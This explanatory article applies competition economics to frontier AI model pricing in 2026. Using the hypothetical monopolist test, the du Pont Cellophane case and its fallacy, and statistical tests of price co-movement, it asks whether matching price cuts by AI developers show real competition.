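# Do frontier AI models constrain one another's prices? Price co-movement and the Cellophane fallacy

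## Market power, substitutes and how AI models are sold

A handful of companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and charge for access per unit of text. On 22 September 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, launched cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). Do these launches show that each company limits what the other can charge?

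Many observers think frontier AI models constrain one another's prices. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Woolf (2026) saw a "clear tit-for-tat" and attributed the pressure on prices to the many large language models (LLMs) that can substitute for one another. Competition economists developed the concepts for judging such an inference long before anyone sold an AI model.

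### Market power and related terms

Market power is the ability to keep price above the competitive level, or quality below it, for a sustained time without losing so many sales that doing so becomes unprofitable. The competitive price is the price that would hold if sellers competed effectively. For example, the only pharmacy on an island has market power if it charges a third more than mainland pharmacies year after year and its costs are no higher than theirs.

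Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Once a model is trained, the marginal cost of answering another request is mostly computing time and electricity. A price above marginal cost does not by itself prove market power. In *Market Power and Market Definition in Monopolization Cases*, White (2007) describes sellers with something distinctive to offer, such as a coffee shop with its own character, which charges more than the marginal cost of a cup. If similar shops can open easily, the difference only covers the shop's fixed costs, and the shop earns no more than a normal profit. AI developers have very large fixed costs to cover, especially for training.

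A seller faces a competitive constraint when its customers' ability to switch to a rival limits how far it can raise its price or lower its quality. A café faces one if charging 50 cents more would send its morning customers to the café next door. According to Mondaq's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities*, EU guidance also counts supply-side constraints, because other producers may switch existing capacity to the product or new firms may enter. When it defines a market, though, the European Commission looks mainly at what customers would do.

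The relevant market is the set of products that are close enough substitutes for an analyst to count them together. The relevant market for butter may include margarine, but it does not include motor oil.

Economists use elasticities to measure how closely products substitute for one another. Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when its price rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent price rise cuts a model's use by 2 percent, its own-price elasticity is −2, though economists often drop the minus sign. Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when a rival's price rises by 1 percent. If the same price rise increases a rival model's use by 0.5 percent, the cross-price elasticity is 0.5.

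### The hypothetical monopolist test

Competition authorities decide whether products are close enough substitutes to belong in the same market by imagining that one firm owns them all. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market definition* describes the US version of this test for mergers. It assumes that a profit-maximising firm is the only present and future seller of the products, and that the terms of all other products stay fixed. The analyst asks whether this firm would probably impose a small but significant and lasting price rise on at least one of its products, or worsen its terms in some other way. In Europe, analysts look for the smallest market in which a price rise of 5 to 10 percent would be profitable, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *European Commission adopts revised market definition notice*.

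In a hypothetical example, models A and B each sell 100 units a month at $10 a unit, with a marginal cost of $4 a unit.

1. The analyst starts with the narrowest set, model A alone. Its owner earns $6 on each of 100 units, or $600.
2. The analyst supposes a 5 percent price rise, to $10.50. Each remaining sale now earns $6.50, so the owner needs about 92.3 sales to earn $600 again. It can afford to lose 7.7 percent of its sales and no more.
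3. The analyst estimates how many sales A would really lose. Say the answer is 15 units, of which 9 go to B and 6 go elsewhere. The owner then earns 85 × $6.50 = $552.50. The rise does not pay, so A is not a market on its own.
4. The analyst adds the closest substitute, B, and gives both models to one owner, who raises the price of A and leaves B alone. The owner loses $47.50 on A, as before, but the 9 units that move to B bring in 9 × $6 = $54. The rise now pays, by $6.50, and A and B together form a relevant market. Had it still not paid, the analyst would have added the next closest substitute and tried again.

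In general, the price rise in step 2 breaks even when the owner loses a share of its sales equal to x / (x + m), where x is the price rise and m is the margin (price minus marginal cost), both as shares of the original price. Here that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7 percent. If marginal cost were $8, the margin would be only 20 percent and the break-even loss would be a fifth of sales. A seller with a high margin loses more profit with each customer who leaves, so fewer departures are enough to deter it from raising the price.

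Step 4 depends on the diversion ratio, which is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a particular rival after a price rise. B gained 9 of the 15 sales that A lost, so the ratio from A to B is 60 percent. If it had been 50 percent, B would have gained only $45 and the price rise would have been unprofitable overall.

In the example, the price rise on A alone lost money even though A kept 85 of its 100 sales. *Comments on EC evaluation of 1997 Market Definition Notice* (Andreu, Edwards-Warren and colleagues, 2020) calls it a common misconception that all or most customers must regard two products as substitutes. Only a sufficient proportion need to. A company that would never move its software off one developer's model may still get a low price because other companies would move theirs.

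Five percent of zero is zero, so the test is of little use for free digital services, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes. For a free chatbot, an analyst would have to test worse terms instead, such as a lower cap on daily messages. The result also depends on the starting price to which the analyst applies the 5 percent increase, a problem for which the US Supreme Court's 1956 Cellophane decision is known.

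### How developers sell models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of three kinds of business. Developers train the models. Hosts own or rent the computers that run them, and include the large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) and specialists such as Together AI and Cerebras. Resellers, of which OpenRouter is the largest, offer many models from many hosts through one interface. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee when a customer buys credit. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by running its own models on its own cloud.

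The same model is therefore available from several sellers. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through all three large clouds. On Amazon's cloud alone, AWS (2026) offered Claude Opus 5 by two routes. Through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic charges its own standard rates and Amazon only collects payment. Amazon Bedrock has its own regional prices and Amazon bills the customer, as Anthropic's *Pricing* explains. Bedrock also carries OpenAI's models. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the lower price the same day. The two price lists changed together because both included the same model, so counting sellers would overstate the number of independent rivals.

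A business whose software calls a model through an API, the interface for such requests, pays for each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. People who use a chat service or a coding tool tend to pay a flat subscription with a cap on use. Subscribers can get more use for the same monthly fee, so tracking fees alone would miss some changes in what they get for their money. When OpenAI lowered API prices for two models in July 2026, it left subscription fees and quotas unchanged, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. Subscribers still gained, because their use of the two models now counted for less of the quota, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Anthropic raised its subscribers' usage limits when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as Oberoi reported in *Anthropic's new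 Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026).

Sellers quote API prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text the customer sends), output (the text the model writes) and cached input (text the host has already processed and kept). Some sellers also meter reasoning tokens, the intermediate text a model produces before it answers. Demirer and colleagues explain that the rates roughly follow the computing work involved. Output costs more than input because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer piece by piece. Cached input needs almost no new computing work.

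Anthropic charges $4 for input to Claude Opus 5.5, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Putting text into the cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the input rate, depending on how long it stays there. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, had the same structure. Anthropic also halves the price of jobs that can wait, doubles the Opus 5.5 rates for faster output, adds 10% for processing inside the United States and negotiates private discounts with some customers.

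Cached input has a low unit price but can have a large effect on the total bill. In an example from Anthropic's price list, a coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 50 cents in tokens, or about 35 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. The effect is larger for AI agents, programs that carry out a long task by calling a model repeatedly, because they resend the whole conversation at every turn. Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99 percent of token spending in agentic coding.

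Woolf's figure looks too high as a share of dollars. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model's input and output rates are 20 percent lower than those of Opus 5, its cached rate is 60 percent lower, and typical work costs 40 percent less overall. If lower rates account for the whole saving, cached input made up about half of a typical Opus 5 bill. Woolf's figure may be a share of tokens, or may describe unusually long sessions. Either way, an analyst who follows only a model's input price will misjudge what its customers pay.

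The last distinction is between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters, or weights, private and decides who may host the model and on what terms. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so any firm with the hardware can run the model and sell access. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 serving some open-weight models. They also found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Competition to host an open-weight model can therefore be fierce while competition to develop closed models is much weaker, so we can infer little about competition among developers from evidence about hosts.

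As of December 2026, the main sellers of closed frontier models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers compete with them, mostly at lower prices. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are known for open-weight models, as well as Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Z.AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi. The prices below come from Anthropic's and Woolf's lists and from Franzen's comparison in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026). Google's prices are the rates due to apply from 1 December, as given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

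| Developer | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | Woolf |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | Anthropic |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 20.00 | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | Woolf |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Anthropic |
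| xAI | Grok 4.7 (prompts up to 200,000 tokens) | 2.00 | 6.00 | Franzen |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.25 | 4.25 | Franzen |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (off-peak) | 0.66 | 1.98 | Franzen |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | Franzen |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Anthropic |

### Three claims to keep apart

Several of these prices match to the cent. Concluding from this that competition is working involves three separate claims: that the prices of rival models move together, that customers would switch if one developer charged more, and that no developer has market power.

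Prices can move together even when no customer would switch between sellers. Bakeries in two distant towns both charge less after a good harvest because flour is cheaper, though nobody travels between the towns for bread. Anthropic and OpenAI each explained their September prices similarly, saying they were passing on savings from more efficient computing. Both may also have been responding to other competitors. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro if OpenAI hadn't cut Luna's price by 80 percent in July. If cheap open-weight models pushed both developers' prices down, those prices would fall together however few customers moved between the two. Showing that customers would switch requires knowing how many would leave after a given price rise and where they would go.

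Customers' readiness to switch does not rule out market power either. Suppose one developer can serve a certain quality of model for $4 per million tokens, and no rival can do it for less than $9. The leader charges $8.90. Its rivals do constrain that price, because customers would leave at $9.50, and if the rivals' costs fell to $8, the leader would cut its price to $7.90 within days. Yet it charges about twice what customers would pay if several firms had its technology. White reaches the same result in a more general case, where a dominant firm faces a fringe of smaller competitors with higher costs. He writes that a monopolist and a competitive firm would both answer yes if asked whether their prices respond to those of other sellers.

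## The Cellophane case and the error named after it

In 1947 the US government sued the chemical company du Pont for monopolising the trade in cellophane, a transparent wrapping film. A federal court in Delaware found for du Pont, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1956 by four votes to three. The Court had to decide whether customers' readiness to switch to other products ruled out a monopoly. Economists now treat the majority's reasoning as the standard example of wrongly inferring competition from substitution.

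### One maker of cellophane, many makers of wrapping

Du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States, and a company called Sylvania made the rest. Justice Stanley Reed, who wrote for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, was willing to assume that du Pont had monopoly power if cellophane was a market of its own. Du Pont argued that it sold in a wider market for flexible packaging materials, alongside waxed paper, aluminium foil, plastic films such as Pliofilm, and glassine, a glossy and partly transparent paper. Measured by area of wrapping, du Pont's share of that market in 1949 was 17.9 percent. (Reed at one point gives 17.9 percent as the share of all cellophane. The table in his appendix puts cellophane from both makers at about 23 percent.)

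The outcome therefore depended on which products belonged in the market. Reed included products that were "reasonably interchangeable by consumers for the same purposes". Every food use he examined also relied on other wrapping materials. Cellophane supplied about 7 percent of the wrapping for bakery products, 35 percent for meat and poultry and 47 percent for fresh produce. Only cigarette makers relied on it heavily, using it for 75 to 80 percent of packs.

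Customers also moved between materials. Candy makers switched to glassine in the 1930s, and some frozen-food companies chose waxed paper in the late 1940s. Shops that sold fresh meat went back and forth between cellophane and Pliofilm, which was becoming more popular even though it cost more.

Cellophane cost two or three times as much as the most popular papers. In 1949, moisture-proof cellophane cost 2.3 cents per 1,000 square inches and bleached glassine cost 1 cent. Reed did not think this gap put cellophane and the papers in separate markets. The trial judge had found that large buyers such as General Foods and Armour watched the price closely and would use more cellophane if du Pont cut the price, but not at the current price. He had also found that du Pont considered the prices of waxed paper and glassine when it set its own.

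Reed wrote that if a slight cut in cellophane's price won many customers from other wrappings, this would indicate a high cross-price elasticity and a shared market. His opinion contains no estimate of that elasticity. He relied on the trial judge's finding that customers were very sensitive to price and quality. The judge thought this sensitivity kept du Pont from having monopoly control over cellophane's price.

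Reed's evidence was about what customers did at the prices du Pont was already charging, and his mistake was the conclusion he drew from it. He did not argue that prices had moved together.

### Which prices moved together

Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the three dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court, thought price movements counted against du Pont. Between 1924 and 1932, du Pont cut the price of plain cellophane by 84 percent, while the price of glassine stayed the same. Between 1933 and 1946, the price of cellophane fell by a further 21 percent, while glassine and waxed paper became more expensive. Warren argued that if customers had been switching in large numbers, the paper makers would have had to respond to these cuts.

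Sylvania did respond. The trial judge found that it "absolutely and immediately" followed every change du Pont made, and even backdated its price lists to the day du Pont's new price took effect. The closest co-movement in the case was therefore between the two firms inside the alleged monopoly.

Du Pont and Sylvania sold much the same film, so neither could have charged noticeably more than the other for long, and to that extent each constrained the other. But Sylvania had little reason to charge less than du Pont. It made moisture-proof cellophane, by far the more popular kind, under a patent licence that du Pont granted in 1933. The licence set a prohibitive royalty on anything Sylvania sold above 20 percent of the two companies' combined moisture-proof sales. Until du Pont dropped that clause in 1945, Sylvania could gain only limited business by undercutting du Pont. Warren thought the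 episode illustrated how "a few sellers tend to act like one". Two sellers' prices can match whether they compete hard or hardly at all.

Warren's inference from the price of glassine is weaker than it looks. If many mills made glassine and already sold it at about cost, they could not have matched du Pont's price cuts. They would have lost sales instead, and price data alone would not have revealed the competition. Statistical tests that infer a market from price co-movement must account for the same possibility.

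Warren's evidence on sales and on du Pont's own opinions is more persuasive. In 1929 cellophane cost seven times as much as glassine, and in 1949 it still cost more than twice as much. Yet du Pont's output rose from about 361,000 pounds in 1924 to 133.5 million pounds in 1947. Warren could not believe that businesses would have bought so much cellophane if a close substitute had been available for a fraction of the price. Before du Pont entered the business, its development department had reported that glassine was "so inferior that it belongs in an entirely different class". A du Pont survey of likely competition in 1950 did not mention glassine or waxed paper.

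Warren also pointed out that when du Pont's operating return on cellophane fell below 26 percent in 1947, the company raised the price by 7 percent and earned more in 1948. However, the trial judge found that du Pont's increases after 1947 followed higher costs for labour and raw materials. A competitive firm would also have raised its price in response to higher costs, so the episode is not the direct proof it appears to be that an increase would be profitable.

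### Du Pont's profits in cellophane and rayon

The economists Stocking and Mueller (1955) criticised the trial court's decision a year before the Supreme Court ruled. Their paper, *The cellophane case and the new competition*, compared du Pont's returns on cellophane with its returns on rayon, a textile fibre. Warren set out their figures in a footnote to his dissent.

The first American rayon producer earned 64.2 percent on its investment in 1920, which attracted du Pont and other companies to the industry. Du Pont lost money in 1921 and then averaged roughly 32 percent over the next four years. Firms kept entering, and in 1930 six new producers brought the total to 20. That year the industry's average return fell to 5 percent and du Pont lost money on rayon. From the start of the Depression in 1929 through the recession of 1938, du Pont averaged 29.6 percent before tax on cellophane and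 6.3 percent on rayon.

White points out that du Pont's share of rayon production was below 20 percent, about the same as its supposed share of flexible packaging. If the makers of waxed paper and foil had restrained du Pont as much as other rayon producers did, we would expect its returns on cellophane and rayon to be more similar.

It was also much harder to enter the cellophane market. In 1924, two senior employees left the French company that owned the secret process and took the process with them. The U.S. Supreme Court dissenters thought Sylvania could not have started production otherwise. Olin Industries, a substantial firm, tried for 15 years to make cellophane, spent about $1 million and gave up in 1944.

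Du Pont earned 15.9 percent after tax on cellophane between 1937 and 1947, but this did not persuade Reed, who wanted to know what other packaging makers and other prosperous industries had earned in the same years. His request was reasonable, and the rayon figures only partly meet it because they cover one other product in one company. Some of the return may also have rewarded du Pont for inventing moisture-proof cellophane. But such a reward still comes from a price above cost, so it might justify du Pont's market power without showing that the company had none.

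Stocking and Mueller concluded that du Pont had "significant and continuing monopoly power". Warren pointed out that Reed quoted what their article said about the physical properties of wrappings but left out this conclusion.

### Why a price rise looks unprofitable even to a monopolist

The trial judge had written that du Pont would have lower sales and smaller profits if it raised its price. The same is true of any seller already charging its most profitable price.

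Suppose a seller raises its price by 1 percent. It gains an amount equal to 1 percent of its revenue, from the customers who stay. Let *e* be its own-price elasticity without the minus sign, and let *m* be its margin as a share of price. It loses *e* percent of its sales and gives up the margin on each, which costs it *e* × *m* percent of revenue. The rise pays if *e* × *m* is below 1 and loses money if *e* × *m* is above 1. At the most profitable price, a small change in either direction makes no difference, so *e* × *m* must equal 1. With price *p* and marginal cost *c*, this gives

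(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*

We can get the same result with calculus. Profit is (*p* − *c*)*q*, where the quantity sold, *q*, depends on the price. The derivative of profit with respect to price is *q* + (*p* − *c*) × d*q*/d*p*. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives the formula above, because *e* is −(d*q*/d*p*) × (*p*/*q*).

Werden (1998), in *Demand Elasticities in Antitrust Analysis*, also derives the formula and warns that it uses the elasticity at the monopoly price, which usually differs from the elasticity at other prices. Elasticity normally rises with price, because customers who would ignore an increase on a cheap product look for alternatives once it is expensive.

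Suppose a product has demand *Q* = 100 − *P*, costs 20 per unit to make, and has no fixed costs. The competitive price is then also 20.

| Price | Units sold | Elasticity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 21 | 79 | 0.27 | 79 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.50 | 1,600 |
| 63 | 37 | 1.70 | 1,591 |

A monopolist would charge 60. Its margin is 40/60, or two thirds, and its elasticity is 1.5, which matches the formula. If an analyst applies the hypothetical monopolist test and raises the price by 5 percent to 63, sales fall from 40 units to 37 and profit falls from 1,600 to 1,591. The analyst concludes that the product is too narrow to be a market, adds whatever the lost customers bought instead, and may end up with a market in which the monopolist has a small share.

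The same analyst would reach the opposite conclusion by starting from the competitive price. Raising the price from 20 to 21 reduces sales by one unit in 80 and increases profit from zero to 79. A single owner of this product could keep raising the price profitably up to 60.

The Cellophane fallacy is the mistake of treating substitution at an already monopolistic price as proof that the seller has no market power. By charging 60, the monopolist has already lost half the sales it would make at 20. Some of the remaining buyers are close to leaving too, so an analyst who looks only at those who remain will find plenty of substitutes.

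Nelson's *Monopoly Power, Market Definition, and the Cellophane Fallacy* gives a similar example in which the monopoly price is $5.50, where elasticity is 1.22, and the competitive price is $1, where elasticity is 0.11. Demand therefore looks about eleven times as sensitive to price when a monopolist sells the product.

The fallacy doesn't depend on elasticity rising with price. Suppose elasticity were 1.5 at every price. With a cost of 20, the monopoly price would again be 60, and raising the price above that would reduce profit, although raising it from 20 would still increase profit. An analyst who measured the elasticity correctly at today's price could still go wrong by asking whether a further increase would be profitable.

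An elasticity measured at today's price is useful if we read it through the formula. An elasticity of 1.5 means that customers leave when the price goes up, which Reed would have taken as a sign of competition. If the seller is maximising profit, it also means two thirds of the price is margin. To decide whether that margin reflects market power, we need to know about fixed costs and entry, since White's coffee shop also charges more than marginal cost.

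This does not prove that du Pont was a monopolist, because a competitive firm would also lose money by raising its price. Reed's evidence was consistent with either conclusion. White lists economists and judges who have nonetheless defined market power as the ability to "raise" prices. A reader who takes that to mean raising them from their current level will repeat the majority's mistake. White prefers to say that a monopolist maintains a high price.

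The example also shows why a monopolist may cut its price. If unit cost falls from 20 to 10, the most profitable price falls from 60 to 55. With this demand curve, the monopolist passes on half of the saving because the profit from extra sales exceeds what it loses by charging existing buyers less. The trial judge found that du Pont reduced the price of cellophane between 1924 and 1935 as its manufacturing costs declined, and Warren replied that an enlightened monopolist would do the same. A monopolist with the computing savings that Anthropic and OpenAI cited in September 2026 would also have cut its price.

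### Several sellers with a high price

The same error can occur when no firm has a monopoly. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar products that each cost 20 per unit to make. Each firm's sales equal 50 minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. When both charge the same price *P*, they sell 100 − *P* units between them, as the monopolist did above.

If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about 46.67 and together they earn about 1,422. This price is well above cost because the products differ and some customers prefer one to the other. The two products form a market under the hypothetical monopolist test, because a single owner of both could raise the prices by 5 percent, to 49, and earn 1,479.

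Now suppose that both firms charge 60, either through an agreement or because each has learned to expect the other to follow. Together they earn 1,600, and raising both prices to 63 would reduce this to 1,591. By the same test, the market now appears wider than A and B, and the higher the firms have kept their prices, the more outside products the analyst will include.

Evidence of switching between the two firms would also look reassuring. At a price of 60, each firm's own elasticity is 3, so a firm that alone raised its price by 1 percent would lose about 3 percent of its sales, half of them to its rival. Customers regard the products as substitutes and neither firm could profitably raise its price alone, yet both charge three times their cost.

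In this example, the speed of the response keeps the price at 60. If A cuts its price to 57 and B does not react, A's profit rises from 800 to 851. If B matches the cut at once, A's profit falls to 795.50. A firm that expects its rival to follow within hours has less to gain from a cut than one whose rival takes months. Rapid matching like that of du Pont and Sylvania can therefore support a high price. It can also occur in a real price war, where each firm matches to avoid losing customers. The two situations differ in how far the price is from cost, which an observer can't infer from the matching alone.

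An analyst who knows a firm's margin can use it as a clue to whether the firm sets its price independently. If it does, its margin should equal 1 divided by its own elasticity. At the coordinated price of 60, this formula gives a margin of one third, but the actual margin is two thirds, so each firm could raise its profit by cutting its price if its rival's price stayed the same. The comparison needs reliable figures for both elasticity and marginal cost, and the formula does not fit a firm that keeps its price low now to attract future customers.

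### Prices below cost

The opposite mistake occurs when today's price is too low. Suppose a telephone line costs $30 a month to supply, a regulator caps its price at $15, and a mobile plan that customers like equally well costs $31. A 10 percent increase, to $16.50, drives nobody away, so the mobile plan does not look like a substitute. If the line were priced at $30, a 10 percent increase would raise the price to $33, and everyone would switch to the mobile plan. By starting from $15, the analyst defines the market too narrowly and sees market power that the telephone company would not have without the cap.

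Aron and Burnstein (2010), in *Regulatory Policy and the Reverse Cellophane Fallacy*, examine this problem in telephone service and argue that it can make regulation perpetuate itself. A regulator that will not lift a price cap until the company lacks market power keeps finding market power, because the cap holds the price too low for rivals to look attractive. They tested the idea on local telephone areas in one US state in 2004 and concluded that the relative lack of competition in rural areas should not count as evidence that the telephone company could exploit customers there if the regulator freed its prices.

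Investors, like regulators, can keep prices below cost. Suppose two AI developers both charge $10 per million tokens, which cost them $20 to provide, hoping to win customers who will stay. An open-weight model that would suit many of those customers costs $21. If both developers raised their prices to $11, hardly anyone would move to the open-weight model, and an analyst would conclude that the two developers were in a market of their own. At $22, many customers would move. Strong evidence that customers stay with frontier models during a price war would therefore be a poor guide to what the developers could charge after it.

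Today's switching exaggerates the strength of substitutes if frontier models are overpriced, and understates it if developers sell them at a loss. Knowing which way to adjust the evidence therefore requires at least a rough idea of the competitive price of an AI model. The direction could also differ between products of the same company, such as a subscription with heavy users and an API that charges per token.

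### Why mergers are different

The hypothetical monopolist test usually starts from current prices because competition authorities designed it for mergers, where they want to know whether a deal will make customers worse off than they are now. Suppose the monopolist that charges 60 wants to buy the maker of the product its last few customers would switch to. That product prevents the monopolist from charging more than 60, and the purchase would remove that restraint. Substitution at today's price is then the right evidence, even though today's price is three times cost.

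In a monopolisation case, the usual question is whether the price is already too high. Evidence that something stops the seller from charging even more is no help in answering that question. White notes an exception for cases about future conduct, such as when a plaintiff asks a court to block a planned exclusive contract. In those cases the court can ask, as it would for a merger, whether the conduct would allow a further price increase.

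Merger authorities can also commit the fallacy if the firms in a market are already coordinating. Under the US merger guidelines in force in 2007, which Nelson quotes, officials were to start from prevailing prices unless there were strong signs of coordination, in which case they were to use "a price more reflective of the competitive price". Nelson thought this exception should probably also apply when a single firm was already using market power.

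Glasner and Sullivan, in *The Logic of Market Definition*, trace the confusion to the idea that a market exists independently of the alleged harm. They argue that an analyst must first say how customers might be harmed, and can only then decide which products to include and which price to start from. One company can belong to several relevant markets in the same case, one for each theory of harm. They credit Stocking with perhaps the earliest clear explanation of the Supreme Court's error, in a 1957 article.

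On this view, the evidence a regulator needs about AI developers depends on the question it is asking. If Anthropic proposed to buy OpenAI, the regulator would want to know how many customers switch between the two at current prices. The same data would not settle whether a few developers already have market power.

The courts found ways around the difficulty but never overruled the 1956 decision in a later monopolisation case of the same kind.

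In *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 merger case, the Supreme Court allowed narrower "submarkets" within a broad market of interchangeable products, according to the Mercatus Center. Judges could identify a submarket from practical signs such as distinct customers, distinct prices and sensitivity to price changes. This let them define a market as narrow as cellophane alone, but buyers' sensitivity to price changes still depends on the price at which judges observe it.

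### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to run the hypothetical monopolist test from the competitive price. Nelson objects that anyone who knows the competitive price can compare it with the actual price without defining a market. He concludes that courts should consider shares, entry, profits and pricing together and settle on the market that fits all of them, rather than define the market first. This avoids the circular reasoning but leaves more to the judgment of whoever weighs the evidence.

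Sometimes an analyst can find the competitive price by comparing places. Nelson and White (2003), in *Market Definition and the Identification of Market Power in Monopolization Cases*, describe how the US Federal Trade Commission did this when Staples tried to merge with Office Depot, another chain of office-supply superstores. The chains' prices were highest in cities with one chain, lower in cities with two and lowest in cities with three, so the Commission could use the three-chain cities as a benchmark. The method works for shops and airline routes but not for products with a single national market. AI developers sell the same models everywhere over the internet, so there is no city with more competing developers to use as a comparison.

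Nelson and White's own proposal starts from a price decrease. They call it the SSNDP test, for a "small but significant nontransitory decrease in price". It applies when someone accuses a firm of shutting out a rival, and it has two steps:

1. Estimate how much the rival would have sold if the firm had not shut it out.
2. Ask whether those sales would have made the firm charge at least 5 percent less for a year or more.

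If so, the firm probably has market power and has used it. Suppose the monopolist that charges 60 has kept out a rival that would have sold 10 units. With the rival present, the monopolist would face demand of 90 − *P*, and its best price would be 55, about 8 percent lower, so the answer is yes. We can reach this answer without defining a market or working out that the competitive price is 20.

The test can miss a monopoly when the rival is small. A rival with only 4 units to sell would have lowered the price by 3.3 percent, to 58, even though the monopolist charges three times its cost. Nelson and White would therefore count everything the rival might have sold in the long run, along with the sales of any similar firms that the same conduct kept out. This makes the first step, which already estimates something that never happened, more speculative.

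They discuss other ways the test could mislead. Firms that coordinate might make room for a newcomer by selling less, so that its arrival would leave the price unchanged. An overconfident newcomer might build too much capacity and push the price below a level anyone could sustain, so that its failure would look like the result of exclusion. A corner delicatessen might avoid a 5 percent price cut by stopping a departing manager from opening next door, even though other people could open one just as easily. A negative result means only that this particular conduct did not raise the price, and the firm may still have market power.

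The test's main limitation for AI models is that it applies only when a rival has been excluded. A regulator could use it if, for example, a cloud company with a stake in one developer refused to rent computers to another. The regulator could not use it to interpret a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither has shut the other out.

Nelson also suggests a simpler approach that needs no excluded rival, which is to consider price cuts as well as price increases. The cut must be large. If the monopolist in the example cut its price from 60 to 57, it would gain three units, much as it would lose three by going to 63, and the analyst would still be looking at customers for whom the product was barely worth its price. A large cut is more informative because it shows who buys at prices closer to cost. Du Pont's 84 percent cut and OpenAI's 80 percent cut to the price of GPT-5.6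 Luna in July 2026 were both large enough. But du Pont's costs were also falling, which lowered the competitive price. Even a large cut brings the price closer to the competitive level only if costs have fallen by less.

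## Statistical tests that infer a market from price co-movement

The hypothetical monopolist test needs a starting price, and economists disagree about which one to use when the current price may already be monopolistic. Some have tried to define markets instead by testing whether the prices of two products have moved together over time. These tests don't require knowing the competitive price or the quantities sold. Forni (2004), in *Using Stationarity Tests in Antitrust Market Definition*, recommended such a test particularly for cases about dominant firms and agreements between competitors, where the Cellophane fallacy is most likely to arise.

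### Why switching should tie prices together

Suppose wholesale petrol costs 5 cents a gallon more in one city than in another, and moving it between them costs 2 cents a gallon. Traders will buy in the cheaper city and sell in the more expensive one, which economists call arbitrage, until the gap shrinks to 2 cents.

When products differ, buyers can have the same effect by switching between them. Rogowsky and Shughart (1981), in *Market Definition in Antitrust Analysis*, quote an example from the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Mutton sold for about nine eighths the price of beef, and people were almost as willing to eat one as the other. Jevons argued that if beef became scarce, people would eat more mutton rather than pay more for beef, so the ratio of the two prices would hardly change.

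Jevons argued that if buyers switch between two goods, the goods' prices will move together. Price tests are used to infer switching from co-movement, which is safe only if nothing else makes the prices move together.

### Correlations and price gaps

The simplest test uses the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of two prices divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the prices rise and fall together along an exact straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

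Stigler and Sherwin (1985), in *The Extent of the Market*, used the similarity of price movements as their test of a market. They correlated price changes as well as price levels, because any two prices that rise with inflation for several years will have highly correlated levels.

In one application, Stigler and Sherwin studied wholesale petrol prices in Chicago, Detroit and New Orleans from 1980 to 1982. *Quantitative techniques in competition analysis* (Hoehn, Langenfeld and colleagues, 1999), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, describes their method. They took changes between every third monthly price and removed the effect of common factors, which matters because the price of crude oil affects petrol everywhere. The correlation was 0.97 between New Orleans and Detroit, 0.79 between New Orleans and Chicago, and 0.77 between Chicago and Detroit. Stigler and Sherwin concluded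 that the three cities were in one market. Detroit's prices were more closely correlated with those in New Orleans than with those in Chicago, which is much nearer, so the coefficient does not simply measure how easily petrol can move between two cities.

In 1981 Ira Horowitz proposed a test that uses the gap between two prices. Let *D*ₜ be the gap in period *t*, and let γ be the level at which it eventually settles. His model is

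*D*ₜ = γ + λ(*D*ₜ₋₁ − γ) + a random error

If γ is 2 cents and λ is 0.5, a gap that starts at 8 cents shrinks to 5 cents, then 3.5, then 2.75. Horowitz expected λ to lie between −1 and 1 for products in the same market, since otherwise the gap would never settle. The clearest sign of a single market was a gap that settled at zero.

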